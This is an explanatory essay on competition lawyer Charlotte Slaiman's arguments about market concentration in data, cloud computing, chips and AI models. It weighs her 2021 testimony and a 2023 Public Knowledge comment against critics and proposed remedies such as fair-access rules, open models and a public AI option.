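# Charlotte Slaiman on market concentration in computing power, cloud services, data and AI models

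## Data and gatekeeper power: the argument before generative AI, 2018 to 2022

Charlotte Slaiman is an American competition lawyer who works on the power that large technology companies hold over businesses that depend on them. She began as a legislative aide to Senator Al Franken, then litigated antitrust cases at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). When the advocacy group Public Knowledge hired her, it singled out her work on a 2017 case against the retailer 1-800 Contacts for manipulating Google's search-advertising auctions. At Public Knowledge she ran competition policy and later, as Vice President, the whole policy team. She returned to the FTC as an adviser to Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter. According to FAS's undated profile *Charlotte Slaiman*, she now works on how to bring about an AI transition that benefits working people.

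Public Knowledge has continued to publish on AI since Charlotte Slaiman left, so her employment dates limit which work could be hers. The group dates her competition work there from September 2018. Its press list calls her Vice President from September 2023 and last mentions her on 8 January 2024. CES's *Charlotte Slaiman*, a speaker page for the Las Vegas technology show, still lists her in that job two days later. Project Liberty's *Charlotte Slaiman* lists her as an adviser to FTC Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter by the time of a summit in November 2024, so she changed jobs between January and November. She was at Public Knowledge when it sent the White House a comment on AI in July 2023, so she may have written it, but the dates alone don't establish that. Her former colleagues wrote anything the group published after November 2024. The adviser post has also ended. Broadband Breakfast's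 *Former FTC Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter Joins NYU Law* (2026) reports that Slaughter lost her Supreme Court fight with President Trump over her removal from the agency.

Public Knowledge, a nonprofit in Washington, has campaigned for more than twenty years for an open internet, free expression and affordable communications. It has also taken money from companies it wants Congress to regulate. ProMarket, an online publication on competition policy, disclosed under an article by Slaiman that Public Knowledge's past funders include Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google.

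The AI stack is the set of layers needed to supply AI: chips, cloud computing (processing capacity and storage for rent), data, foundation models and the products built on them. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many uses. Firms that operate at several layers are vertically integrated. Regulators now commonly use these terms. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes authorities on both sides of the Atlantic investigating the risk of monopoly in key parts of the stack.

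Gatekeeper power is control over a marketplace or an input that rivals must use to reach customers or to compete. In 2021 Slaiman defined it more narrowly, as a dominant platform's power over other businesses' ability to reach their customers, which some economists call bottleneck power. The difference matters for AI, where gatekeepers often control an input such as computing power rather than a route to customers. Her 2021 argument covered only one layer, data.

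### How data strengthens a platform

Slaiman set out the argument on 21 September 2021, at a hearing on big data before the antitrust subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In *Testimony of Charlotte Slaiman* (2021), which she prepared with her colleague Alex Petros, she starts with the platform's position before turning to data. She argues that a dominant platform stands between businesses and their customers, so it can see their dealings with each other. Users stay because other users are there. Each new user costs the platform almost nothing and brings more data. The platform also designs the screen on which people make their choices.

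She then argues that "Twice as much data isn't just twice as good". In her account it is many times better, because data gains value when a company merges it with other data. Google can combine a person's location from an Android phone, tastes from YouTube and interests from search history, so it can predict that person's behaviour better than a company with only one of those sources. A platform can also use what it knows about similar users to fill gaps in what it knows about a person.

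Her best example is a trip across town to a meeting. Google can see the meeting in the user's calendar and email, and Google Maps can work out when to leave. Other companies make good calendars, email programs and navigation apps, but a small company can hardly launch all three together. Economists call this problem dual-market entry, and Slaiman argues that it can keep out a better single product because the entrant has to match the whole bundle.

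Platforms also use the data to design their interfaces. They constantly test which layouts and rankings make people click, and a platform that sells its own goods or services can use the results to steer customers towards them. Amazon decides which seller its "Buy Now" button buys from, and most shoppers press it without realising that other sellers offer the same item.

Slaiman is as worried about data on the businesses that depend on a platform as she is about data on customers. Merchants who sell through a gatekeeper must give it their sales data, which it can use to launch competing products. She cites Jeff Bezos's 2020 testimony to Congress, in which he could not promise that Amazon employees never looked at independent sellers' data. Newspapers had a milder version of the problem. Readers who found an article through Google often landed on a copy in Google's fast-loading page format,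 and the newspaper then depended on Google for figures on who had read it.

Slaiman argues that a rival cannot easily catch up with a platform by collecting its own data. The platforms' standard answer is that data ages quickly, so a newcomer could soon gather enough. She accepts this in theory, but says that the platforms' hold on users matters more than their old data, because those users keep supplying fresh data, which updates the algorithms that help to keep them. In *Response to Questions for the Record* (2021), her written answers to senators after the hearing, she adds that people trust an unknown brand less and that a firm with one or two products must buy information that a large platform already has. A gatekeeper can also refuse rivals access. She points to Google depriving Microsoft's search engine Bing of data, and to the FTC's lawsuit against Facebook, which alleged that Facebook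 opened its network only to companies that agreed not to compete with it and cut off those that became a threat, including the video app Vine.

Some of these steps are better supported than others. The Facebook episode was an allegation in a pending case. Much of the argument depends on the claim that merging data multiplies its value, for which Slaiman cites a Brookings commentary by Tom Wheeler and gives no measurements. ITIF (2021), a technology think tank, criticized the general idea on the day of the hearing. Its competition specialist, Aurelien Portuese, argued that companies use data to innovate and that data alone does not decide who succeeds. That is true, but it does not answer her point about access. Even if each extra piece of data were worth less than the last, a search engine with few users would still learn more slowly than one with many, and a merchant would still have to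 show its sales to a competitor.

Slaiman adapted the testimony into an article for ProMarket, *How Big Data Fuels Big Tech's Anticompetitive Conduct and Gatekeeping Power* (2021), which had appeared by 29 October. The article keeps the main argument but drops most of the detail on legislation.

### What she asked Congress to do

In her testimony, Slaiman called for a federal privacy law and a new regulator for digital platforms. She did not think competition alone would solve the problem, because companies might compete to exploit personal data. In her written answers, she proposed a new agency run by a bipartisan commission, like the FTC. She also endorsed a set of competition bills then before Congress.

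| Remedy | What it would do | Bills she cited |
|---|---|---|
| Interoperability, portability and delegation | Let users reach Facebook contacts from a rival service, take their data with them, or have a third party manage their settings | ACCESS Act |
| Non-discrimination | Stop dominant platforms from favouring their own products or using business users' private data against them | American Choice and Innovation Online Act (a House bill) |
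| Merger limits | Make it harder for dominant platforms to buy rivals or new sources of data | Platform Competition and Opportunity Act; Competition and Antitrust Law Enforcement Reform Act |
| Structural separation | Let enforcers sue to split off a line of business that creates a conflict of interest | Ending Platform Monopolies Act |
| App store rules | Open phones to other app stores and payment systems | Open App Markets Act |

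Slaiman acknowledged that data portability would not be enough by itself. When a senator asked about the Data Transfer Project, in which Google, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft had agreed to help users move their data, she called such voluntary schemes laudable but insufficient, because without an agency to enforce the commitment, a firm could withhold key data or cut off a rival that threatened it.

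The merger proposals depend most directly on her theory of data. If combining data sources multiplies their value, a platform that buys a company in an apparently unrelated market may strengthen its position in its existing market, and a review limited to overlapping products will miss this. The case for extra scrutiny is much weaker if combining sources adds little value.

### The test of generative AI

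Slaiman testified fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and her examples came from search, shopping and social media. But she had already tied the argument to AI in her written answers, where she defined big data as data sets large enough to be useful for training machine learning algorithms and said that the big platforms had a built-in advantage in collecting them. Anyone who held that view would have expected Google, Meta and Amazon to lead in generative AI, which produces text and images.

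The companies with the most data did not lead in generative AI at first. Manne and Auer (2024), in *From Data Myths to Data Reality*, make this central to their case against data as a barrier to entry. Meta had worked on chatbots for years and arguably held the world's largest collection of real conversations, and Google had been a leader in AI research for a decade. Yet the breakthrough came from OpenAI, which owned neither a social network nor a search engine. In April 2023 ChatGPT reportedly drew 206.7 million unique visitors, against 19.5 million for Google's Bard. The three most visited image generation services that August appeared to be Midjourney, OpenAI's Dall-E and Stable Diffusion, despite the enormous picture libraries at Google and Meta.

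Manne and Auer attribute the result to diminishing returns. Past a certain point more data adds little, so a company only needs enough data, and many companies can get that much. They cite a literature review by the economist Catherine Tucker, who found little evidence of economies of scale or scope in digital data, and an earlier survey of their own that reached the same conclusion. This directly contradicts Slaiman's doubling claim. They add that careful selection can matter more than volume, that AI-generated (synthetic) data may substitute for real data, and that developers such as OpenAI rely largely on public data sets. The data that matters is also often specific to the task. Uber, for example, had no customer records when it began competing with taxi companies that did.

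They also object on conceptual grounds that if using data to improve a product counts as a barrier to entry, then so does any improvement, and the law would in effect require successful firms to compete less hard. Slaiman's calendar and Maps example is open to this objection because it describes a useful feature, but her complaints about seller data and cutting off rivals are not, since they concern what a gatekeeper does to others.

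The startups' early lead shows that a company without a platform's user data could train a leading model and win a mass audience with it, which seriously weakens the strong form of the data argument. It cannot show that the lead will last, and Manne and Auer themselves say that these markets "remain in flux" and that they cannot settle whether the startups' success is temporary. Their two reviews date from 2019 and 2021, so the studies behind them concern older digital services, not foundation models.

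Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, takes up the question at the point where the startups' success leaves it open. She directs a journalism centre at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, and thinks that both sides have treated data too much as one undifferentiated pile. She separates four kinds: data from a firm's own users and operations, data it licenses from others, material from the open web, and synthetic data. What matters to her is how they work together over the life of a model. Web text and a firm's own archives go into training. Licensed material improves the model and makes it legally safer to use. Once the model is inside a search engine or an office program, people's questions and clicks show the developer where it fails, and that record goes into the next version. Synthetic data comes last, and she doubts that it levels the field, because good synthetic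 data takes a good model to produce. (She leaves out simulations and synthetic mathematics, where the competitive picture may differ.)

This is close to Slaiman's reply about ageing data, applied to AI: a firm's control over new data matters more than its stock of old data. Radsch gives documented cases of such control. Google trains its models on YouTube videos while telling other companies that doing so breaks YouTube's terms. After Reddit struck a licensing deal with Google and blocked other crawlers, Google's was the only search engine with access to Reddit. Publishers who want to keep their articles out of Google's AI answers risk losing visibility in ordinary search. A federal court also found that Google unlawfully maintained its search monopoly through exclusive agreements, chiefly those that made it the default search engine. The finding gives some support to Slaiman's older complaint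 about Bing, but it concerns search and does not establish that a firm can win the market for AI models through search data.

Radsch concedes, based on her own review, that exclusive deals between content owners and AI developers are "extraordinarily rare", and she accepts that licensed data is unlikely to be decisive while that remains so. She also reports other scholars' view that developers can find substitutes for much proprietary data. In her paper, which is a conceptual framework, she explains how an advantage could build up and shows firms controlling access to data, but she does not estimate how much better a model becomes because its owner also runs a search engine. Without such an estimate, nobody can say whether the feedback loop shuts rivals out or only gives the owner a modest lead.

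The part of Slaiman's 2021 argument about stockpiles of user data now looks weak, since owning the most data did not decide who built the first successful chatbot. The part about continuing access to data is still plausible. It is strongest where the user's behaviour is itself the signal, as in search, but the effect is unmeasured for foundation models. Continuing access may not favour the old platforms, since OpenAI now collects the questions of a vast number of users, and Radsch counts it among the dominant firms. OpenAI had no platform's data when it first succeeded, but it did rely on a big technology company, Microsoft, as its exclusive cloud provider.

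## Cloud and computing power: the two federal inquiries of 2023

OpenAI relied on Microsoft for computing power, the processing capacity used to train and run a model. Few AI developers own enough of it, and most rent it from a cloud provider, usually Amazon, Microsoft or Google. In *Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers*, a filing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, Vipra and Myers West (2023) say that OpenAI and the laboratory DeepMind each tied themselves to a technology giant because they could not supply that capacity themselves.

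The FTC (2023) opened an inquiry into cloud computing on 22 March 2023 and took public comments until 21 June. The White House science office also asked the public that year about AI policy as a whole, and Slaiman's name is on a reply to that request.

In the FTC's *Solicitation for Public Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers*, staff asked twenty questions, including how far AI products depend on the cloud they run on and what it costs a customer to change provider. Answering was voluntary, and the FTC accused no one of wrongdoing. FTC staff counted 102 comments, most of them about competition. Google, the third-largest provider, was among those complaining, and Inquirer Business' *Tech companies including Google gripe about unfair cloud practices* (2023) lists Microsoft among the targets. The trade association NetChoice (2023) argued that the cloud is not a separate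 market because it is only one way to buy information technology.

### How a cloud provider keeps its customers

The most common complaints concerned egress fees, minimum-spend contracts and software licences. Some commenters also objected to cloud credits, a form of investment that matters especially to AI startups.

Cloud providers charge customers an egress fee for moving data out of their cloud, but nothing for moving data in. In October 2022, SiliconANGLE (2022) put list prices at 9 to 12 cents a gigabyte for the first ten terabytes. *Response of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Albrecht and Manne, 2023) gave Amazon's price as 9 cents the following June. At those rates, a company would pay $90,000 to $120,000 to move a million gigabytes elsewhere. The real bill would probably be lower, because the quoted price covers only the first ten terabytes a month and large customers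 negotiate.

Amazon charged 2.3 cents a month to store each gigabyte, so moving data out at 9 cents a gigabyte cost about as much as four months' storage. A company that moves once can absorb that. The fee is a bigger burden for a company that wants to keep its data with one provider and process it with another, because it pays every time the data moves between them. The fee does much less to deter an AI developer that only wants to move a finished model, since transferring a 1,000-gigabyte file would cost about $90.

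Albrecht and Manne defend the fees as a way to recover the real cost of moving data in both directions. At an FTC panel in May (FTC, 2023), Frank Nagle of Harvard Business School said he thought providers probably charge more than their cost, but he gave no figures.

The EU and some large providers have since moved to cut exit fees. Meyers and Bourreau (2025), in *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, note that the EU's Data Act requires providers to drop switching fees by 12 January 2027 and to limit other egress fees. (They wrote for CERRE, a European think tank, and Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that gave the project support or input.) Some large providers have also announced that they will phase the fees out. Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, a proposal for federal legislation, doubts that this will change much while other obstacles remain, such as Microsoft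 charging more for Office licences when a customer moves data out of Azure, its cloud.

The licensing complaint is older than the AI boom. At the FTC's panel, the French economist Frédéric Jenny said that in 2019 Microsoft began requiring Office 365 customers to buy their licences again if they kept their data on another company's cloud, and that it gave no technical reason. Jenny was not a neutral witness, because a trade body for European cloud providers had commissioned his research, but the mechanism is simple: customers stay with Azure because they need Office, even if they would prefer another cloud.

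Minimum-spend contracts give customers a discount for promising to spend a set amount. If a company commits to $1 million a year but needs only $800,000 of services, it still owes the full $1 million. A rival might then offer a better database for $150,000, but the company would have to pay that on top of its commitment, while the existing provider's worse database would cost nothing extra.

An investor that owns a cloud service can give a young company cloud credits, which it can spend only on that service. Steven Weber, a Berkeley professor on the FTC's panel, did not object to technology companies investing in AI startups, but he worried about their paying in credits. He argued that as a startup fits its models to one provider's systems, the two develop together and the models become harder to run elsewhere. Meyers and Bourreau reply that discounts usually help competition, since they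 cut a startup's costs and smaller providers such as Oracle offer them too. They would look more closely at credits that require exclusivity or a very high spending commitment.

They also describe a form of lock-in that is specific to AI and more serious than a fee. A developer that adapts a model with a provider's own tools may get access only to the model's answers and not a copy of the adapted model, in which case it has nothing to move to another provider.

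People disagree about how much all this keeps customers from switching providers. Albrecht and Manne cite a survey in which 70% of companies that use the cloud use more than one provider, and they point out that Dropbox left Amazon's cloud and built its own. But a company that stores its files with Amazon and runs its analysis on Google may be unable to move either one to another provider. Dropbox, with $2 billion in annual revenue, could afford data centres that a startup can't.

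### The diagnosis in the July 2023 comment

Public Knowledge replied to the White House on 7 July with *Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, McPherson and colleagues, 2023). Its four authors are Nicholas Garcia, Lisa McPherson, Meredith Filak Rose and Slaiman, who was then Competition Policy Director. The comment also deals with bias, privacy, copyright and disinformation, and the passage on competition takes up less than a page. Slaiman's job makes her the most likely author of that passage, but all four signed the comment.

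They start, as Slaiman had in 2021, from gatekeeper power, which the large platforms hold by controlling marketplaces in which they also compete. They say a new technology can give newcomers a chance to take market share from established firms and even unseat them. But established firms have come through earlier changes, including the shift to mobile phones, through acquisitions, partnerships, the use of a monopoly in one market to gain ground in another and "in some cases, healthy competition".

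That last item is an important concession. If incumbents sometimes survive because their products are better, survival alone doesn't prove wrongdoing. The history Garcia and colleagues give is also brief, with mobile as its one example and no account of which companies survived by which means, so it is more useful as a reason to watch AI than as a prediction about it.

They then ask policymakers to guard against today's incumbents exploiting their control of data and computing power, which AI developers need, to decide who succeeds in AI. Computing power is a new concern alongside data, which was Slaiman's subject in 2021. Control over computing power takes effect earlier than control over a route to customers, because a company that cannot rent enough processors has no product to sell.

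Their hypothetical example is a cloud provider that refuses to sell computing power to a potential AI competitor at any price unless the competitor hands over an equity stake. They introduce it with "This might look like" and name no company that had done this.

The phrase "at any price" is crucial because it means the startup can pay cash and the provider still refuses. A startup without cash may be glad to pay in shares, and a provider that accepts them is behaving like any other investor. But a provider would turn down cash only if it valued the stake, or some influence over a future rival, more than the rent. If two other large providers had spare capacity, the startup would rent from one of them, so the threat requires both a small number of suppliers and a shortage.

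This also differs from the problem that most of the FTC's commenters described. Egress fees and spending commitments weaken a customer's position after it has chosen a provider, whereas the startup in the hypothetical has not yet gained access.

Garcia and colleagues expect "significant barriers to entry" to push AI towards a consolidated market, but they think newcomers can avoid the most expensive stage of development by adapting open models instead of training their own from scratch.

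### Is computing power a bottleneck?

The first barrier is the fixed costs a developer pays before it has any customers. Vipra and Myers West cite an estimate of $40 million, excluding trial runs, for the final training run of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Spread over 100 million users, that is 40 cents each. A rival with the same costs but one million users would have to recover $40 from each, so fixed costs favour companies that are already large. Universities had largely stopped competing by then. The largest purely academic model of its type used 1% as much computing power as the largest industrial one.

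Albrecht and Manne answer that the cloud lowers this barrier. Meta trained its largest language model on 2,048 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which cost about $10,000 each. Buying them would have cost more than $20 million, while renting the same capacity from Amazon for the 21 days of training would have cost about $2.4 million. Being able to rent from the cloud therefore helps a startup that needs one training run.

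The advantage shrinks with use, however. On the same figures, nine such runs cost more to rent than the chips cost to buy, leaving aside power, buildings and staff. That is about six months of continuous work. A developer that trains one model after another and answers users' questions around the clock never stops paying rent, so it never stops depending on the landlord either. (These are 2023 prices, for models that would now count as small.)

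Albrecht and Manne measure concentration among cloud providers with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of every firm's percentage share and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. They use figures for early 2023 that give Amazon 32% of the market, Microsoft 23%, Google 10%, Alibaba 4% and IBM 3%. These five firms contribute 1,678 to the index. If one company held the remaining 28%, the total would be 2,462, and if 28 companies split it equally, 1,706. Both totals fall in the range classified as moderately concentrated under the merger guidelines of the time.

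They add that cloud services make up only 7 to 12% of the world's spending on information technology, which is close to NetChoice's point. If the market included all of that spending, Amazon's share would be under 4%. The comparison is reasonable for payroll or email, which a company can run on its own machines. It is much less useful for someone training a large model, who would have to find thousands of scarce chips and a place to house them if they didn't rent.

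The shares have hardly moved. Ramzanali gives Amazon 31%, Microsoft 24% and Google 11%, which brings their combined share to 66%, up from 65%. Amazon lost a little ground, while Microsoft and Google gained. He labels the figures as late 2024, but the release he cites came out in February 2024, so they seem to describe the end of 2023. Meyers and Bourreau put the three at about 75% of the public cloud in 2025, which probably reflects a narrower definition more than a sudden rise. They also report that the three won almost all new AI projects in the public cloud. This figure matters most here because it suggests that the market is more concentrated for AI developers than for other customers.

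Amazon cut the price of storage by more than 80% between 2010 and 2023, and a study that Albrecht and Manne cite found that Amazon's prices for ordinary computing fell faster once Microsoft began posting its own prices online in 2014. This is good evidence of competition. But they also quote a January 2022 report which found that Amazon's prices for renting graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, had not fallen since at least 2017. They attribute this to a chip shortage, and they may be right. Even so, their best evidence covers storage and general computing, while AI developers mostly need graphics processors.

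Meyers and Bourreau make the strongest case against the diagnosis, partly because they had two more years of events to examine. By 2025, thousands of foundation models were on the market. Developers were spending a smaller share of their money on initial training and more on adapting and running models, which smaller cloud companies can handle. OpenAI, despite its close ties to Microsoft, had agreed to an $11.9 billion deal with CoreWeave, a specialist in AI computing, and a separate deal with Oracle. Meyers and Bourreau conclude that the three giants' influence on AI had so far been positive on balance, and that there was little evidence these companies had unduly limited developers' choices.

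In their own table, eight of the thirteen developers used more than one cloud company, which is hard to reconcile with total dependence. But eleven used at least one of the big three. The challengers were also small and not fully independent. According to Ramzanali, CoreWeave was worth about a fortieth as much as one of the giants in May 2025, and its customers included Microsoft and its investors included Nvidia.

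The comment was right about concentration, but two years later there was still little sign that the providers had used that concentration to keep developers out. Competition among the three helps explain this, because if one turns a developer away, the other two have reason to take its business, as long as they have chips.

### Scarce chips

Garcia and colleagues treat computing power as something that cloud providers have and can withhold, and do not discuss chips as a separate layer. FTC staff did discuss chips separately, closing their summary by asking how cloud providers would respond to a limited supply of specialised AI chips.

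Vipra and Myers West had already described that layer in detail. Only Nvidia, AMD and Intel designed competitive graphics processors, and probably only TSMC of Taiwan could competitively make the next generation. Nvidia's programming software, CUDA, works with Nvidia's own chips, so a developer that switches to another company's chips may have to rework its code. The large cloud providers were therefore short of chips themselves, and Microsoft reportedly rationed AI hardware among its own teams in early 2023.

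Cloud providers are therefore not the only gatekeepers, since they rely on Nvidia's chips themselves. Nvidia has used its position partly to strengthen the largest cloud providers' rivals. Meyers and Bourreau report that it gave smaller providers, including CoreWeave, early access to new chips and invested in some of these companies. This gives developers more choice, but only for as long as the support serves Nvidia's interests. Google and Amazon have responded by designing their own chips, and Anthropic has used both companies' chips. Meyers and Bourreau cite a Barclays forecast that Nvidia will keep almost all of the market for chips used to train the most advanced models but only about half of the market for chips used to run them.

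Scarcity also lets a provider favor some companies less openly than in the hypothetical. Vipra and Myers West warned in June 2023 that cloud providers had an incentive to reserve scarce capacity for their own models and for companies they had invested in. Ramzanali cites a later FTC report in which one of the giants gave a startup lower priority for scarce chips to serve a large AI partner. This is the closest documented case to what Garcia and colleagues feared, although the provider only had to make the startup wait, rather than refuse to serve it or demand a stake in it as in their example.

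## Proposed remedies: fair access rules, open models and a public option

If a startup's cloud provider serves a favoured partner first, the startup has little legal recourse unless it can prove an antitrust violation. In the July 2023 comment, Garcia, McPherson, Rose and Slaiman proposed three remedies for concentration in AI: rules against discrimination by gatekeepers, open models, and a public alternative to private models. They also asked for an AI regulator.

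### Fair access rules

Garcia and colleagues expect companies to need non-discrimination rules more as the AI market consolidates. They would model these rules on the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill Slaiman had endorsed in 2021.

Congress has never passed the bill. According to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026), the House Judiciary Committee approved one version by 24 votes to 20 in 2021, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved another in 2022, with six Republicans voting against it. The Senate committee did not take up the 2023 version. Senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar introduced a new one on 10 June 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Klobuchar Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Lower Prices, Expand Consumer Choice* lists Public Knowledge, which Slaiman had left by then, among the supporters.

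The core of the bill has stayed the same. It would bar a very large platform from favouring its own products over those of the businesses that use it, limiting those businesses' ability to compete there, or enforcing its terms selectively, if doing so would materially harm competition. The 2026 text, the US Senate's *American Innovation and Choice Online Act*, also forbids a platform from using a merchant's private sales data to compete with that merchant, a practice Slaiman complained about in 2021. A company that broke the law would pay between 1% and 10% of its US revenue for the period of the violation.

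Garcia and colleagues give the example of a language model that recommends products. Suppose someone asks a retailer's assistant for running shoes, and the retailer has its own brand. The 2026 bill lists digital assistants among the platforms it could cover. If it covered this one, the retailer could not present its own shoes more favourably unless it applied neutral standards to every seller. The ranking rule covers only the owner's products, so it would not stop the assistant from recommending another company's shoes because that company had paid. Violations would also be difficult to prove, because a model can answer the same question differently each time and has no separate ranking formula to inspect. An enforcer would have to ask it thousands of questions and look for a pattern.

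The bill also leaves out much of the AI industry. It applies only to companies with average annual revenue of at least $175 billion, and only to platforms whose monthly users equal 34% of Americans over the age of 12. Truth on the Market's *AICOA rises from the grave still looking for a theory of harm* (2026) puts that at about 95 million people. Google could qualify, but a company that lives by selling models probably could not. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, put all business spending on access to foundation models in 2025 at $37 billion, about a fifth of the revenue threshold. (Ownership could change this. The bill treats a 25% stake as control, so ChatGPT could qualify if a company as large as Microsoft owned a quarter of OpenAI.)

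The 2026 version would probably not cover cloud computing either. Under the 2022 and 2023 versions, a platform could qualify by having 100,000 business users, a test that a large cloud provider might have met, but the 2026 version drops it. The cloud provider in Garcia and colleagues' hypothetical, which withholds computing power until a startup hands over shares, would therefore probably fall outside the latest version of the law they recommend.

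Critics' main objection is that the bill has no test of market power. It covers companies because of their size and bans conduct that creates more than a trivial risk to competition. A company that says it acted to protect safety or privacy must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, with records it made at the time. A Truth on the Market post by a colleague of Geoffrey Manne quotes the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, who thinks underenforcement is a serious problem but still wrote that the 2022 bill "deserved to die". Hovenkamp argued that favouring one's own products is an ordinary part of competition, and that the bill would forbid it even for products in which the seller has little power. This is a good objection to a ban on showing Google's maps in Google's search results, but a weaker one to a ban on using merchants' private data.

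Moss (2026), in *The Unpopular Reintroduction of the American Innovation and Choice Online Act*, argues that existing antitrust law already covers such conduct and that courts are a poor place to regulate an industry. The government's search case against Google began in late 2020 and is still going, so she considers the bill's target of a judgment within one year unrealistic. But that delay is also a reason to want something other than existing law, because few AI startups could wait six years.

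Ramzanali, who published a proposal on cloud regulation in 2025, and Akhil Rajan would regulate model developers directly. Their draft law would bar anyone who offers a foundation model from discriminating unreasonably between "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, access or quality. The developer's own products would count as customers. The law would also bar developers from favouring their affiliates when computing capacity is short, charging customers for switching models, or using a customer's private business information to compete with that customer. It would make exceptions for security, fraud and foreign adversaries.

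Their main case is Windsurf, a startup that sold a coding assistant built on other companies' models. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it. Less than a month later Anthropic, which sells its own coding assistant, gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose direct access to Claude models. A company spokesperson said Anthropic was saving capacity for lasting partnerships. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

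Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have prevented this. But a startup about to join Anthropic's chief rival is arguably not in the same situation as other customers, and the draft does not define the phrase. The damage was also limited. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Windsurf now offers Claude again among more than twenty models. But some users had left in the meantime, and a smaller company might have lost too many to recover.

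Customers can also protect themselves by changing suppliers, and they have done so quickly. OpenAI received half of what businesses spent on model access at the end of 2023. Two years later Anthropic led with 40%, ahead of OpenAI with 27% and Google with 21%. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that each leader can still exploit its customers while it leads. That is a reason to regulate leaders, but their draft has no size threshold, so a new developer with three customers would have the same duties as Anthropic. Its definition of a foundation model is so broad that a spam filter seems to fit it.

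### Open models

Garcia and colleagues base their hopes for newcomers on open models. Pre-training, which creates the model, takes enormous computing power, while the later training that adapts it takes much less. A startup can skip pre-training by downloading a pre-trained model for free, so they argue it does not need a special relationship with a cloud provider. They call such models open-source, though "open-weight" is more accurate for most of them because the developer releases the trained parameters but often withholds the data and code.

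Open models have become stronger competitors. Ramzanali and Rajan cite evidence that closed models have lost some of their once significant lead in capability. A small lag hardly matters to a company that summarises insurance claims, but it matters more to one that sells a coding assistant, because its users can easily switch to a product with the newest model. A company whose customers refuse Chinese models also has fewer open models to choose from.

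Open models remove the fixed cost of pre-training, which is the main barrier to small companies, but companies still need computers to run them. Holding a 1,000-gigabyte model takes thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or fewer of the newest chips, which have more memory. A company needs more chips as its users multiply. This cost grows roughly in line with the business, so a small company pays about as much per answer as a large one, apart from bulk discounts.

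The entrant still has to pay for adapting and running the model, which Meyers and Bourreau found to be a growing share of developers' spending. Most of that money goes to a cloud provider, but the entrant can choose which one. Ramzanali and Rajan report that GPT-5 was natively available only on Microsoft's cloud, and Claude on Amazon's and Google's but not Microsoft's. A company with its own copy of a model can run it wherever chips are available, so Garcia and colleagues were right that an open model frees a startup from a special relationship with one cloud provider.

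Somebody also has to pay for the next open model. The companies that release popular ones include Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI. Alibaba has a sound commercial reason to give models away, because some users may rent processors from its cloud. Newcomers depend on such reasons lasting. Developers cannot recall downloaded copies, but they can stop releasing new models or tighten the licence. Meta already requires some heavy users of its Llama models to sign an agreement. If all releases stopped and closed models kept improving, the best open model would fall further behind.

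### A public option

Garcia and colleagues ask the United States to consider a public option for AI, meaning a foundation model that anyone can use and that a democratically accountable body funds and governs. If a private developer raised its prices or cut off a customer, the customer could move to the public model. They also think the public model could be used to test choices that companies now make in private, such as how a chatbot handles political topics.

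In *Public AI*, a paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025) say a public option would need computing power, good data, models, and people who can build and use them. They advise governments to coordinate what already exists instead of trying to own every layer, since commercial suppliers dominate much of what is needed. Their minimum goal is that at least one fully open model, with its data and code published, is always nearly as good as the best private ones.

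Governments had built only parts of this by May 2025. That month, Sieker and colleagues published their paper, and *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) surveyed programmes in nine jurisdictions. The American programme, a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, gives researchers computing power, data and tools. Garcia and colleagues had supported the plans for it. But most of its resources are private donations. Amazon provides computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic provide access to models. A programme that relies on these companies' donations can hardly put competitive pressure on them. New York State finances a computing centre in Buffalo for university researchers, and the European Union supports supercomputers through its AI Factories, but neither provides a model that the public can use.

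Sieker and colleagues put Spain's Alia at the top of their six-level scale of publicness because its data, models and computing are all public. OLMo, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is one level lower because it relies on commercial computing. The scale measures openness, purpose and control, but not whether people would choose Alia over ChatGPT.

A public model would have to stay good enough to attract users. A national government could easily afford one training run on the scale of GPT-4's, but it would also have to pay for new runs as private models improved, keep staff whom private laboratories want to hire, and buy enough processors to answer the public's questions. Sitaraman and Parek doubt that university networks can match private companies without large and lasting funding. A government could spend less by paying for pre-training, publishing the model, and letting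 private companies run it. This would secure the supply of open models without the government having to run a chatbot.

The party in power would be tempted to influence a state chatbot's choices about political speech. Garcia and colleagues distrust companies that make such choices in secret, but they do not explain how to give a democratically accountable body the degree of independence it would need from the government of the day.

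### A regulator, and catastrophic risk

Garcia and colleagues insist that oversight of AI "cannot be voluntary". They would leave existing agencies in charge of their own fields, so the agency that polices job discrimination would also handle biased hiring software. They also want Congress to create a central AI regulator, or greatly expand an existing agency, with power to write and enforce rules. The regulator would lend expertise to other agencies, look for gaps in the law, and set standards for the AI that government buys. Moss, who opposes the Choice Act, also thinks only a specialist regulator could police such detailed rules, but she sees little political support for creating one.

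Garcia and colleagues are encouraged that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft welcomed regulation. This is surprisingly trusting for an organisation that campaigns against gatekeepers. A large company can pay for audits and lawyers that a startup cannot afford, so it may welcome rules that keep competitors out.

American oversight of AI was still mostly voluntary in late 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump on 29 September, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Senate negotiators have also worked on a stronger draft bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

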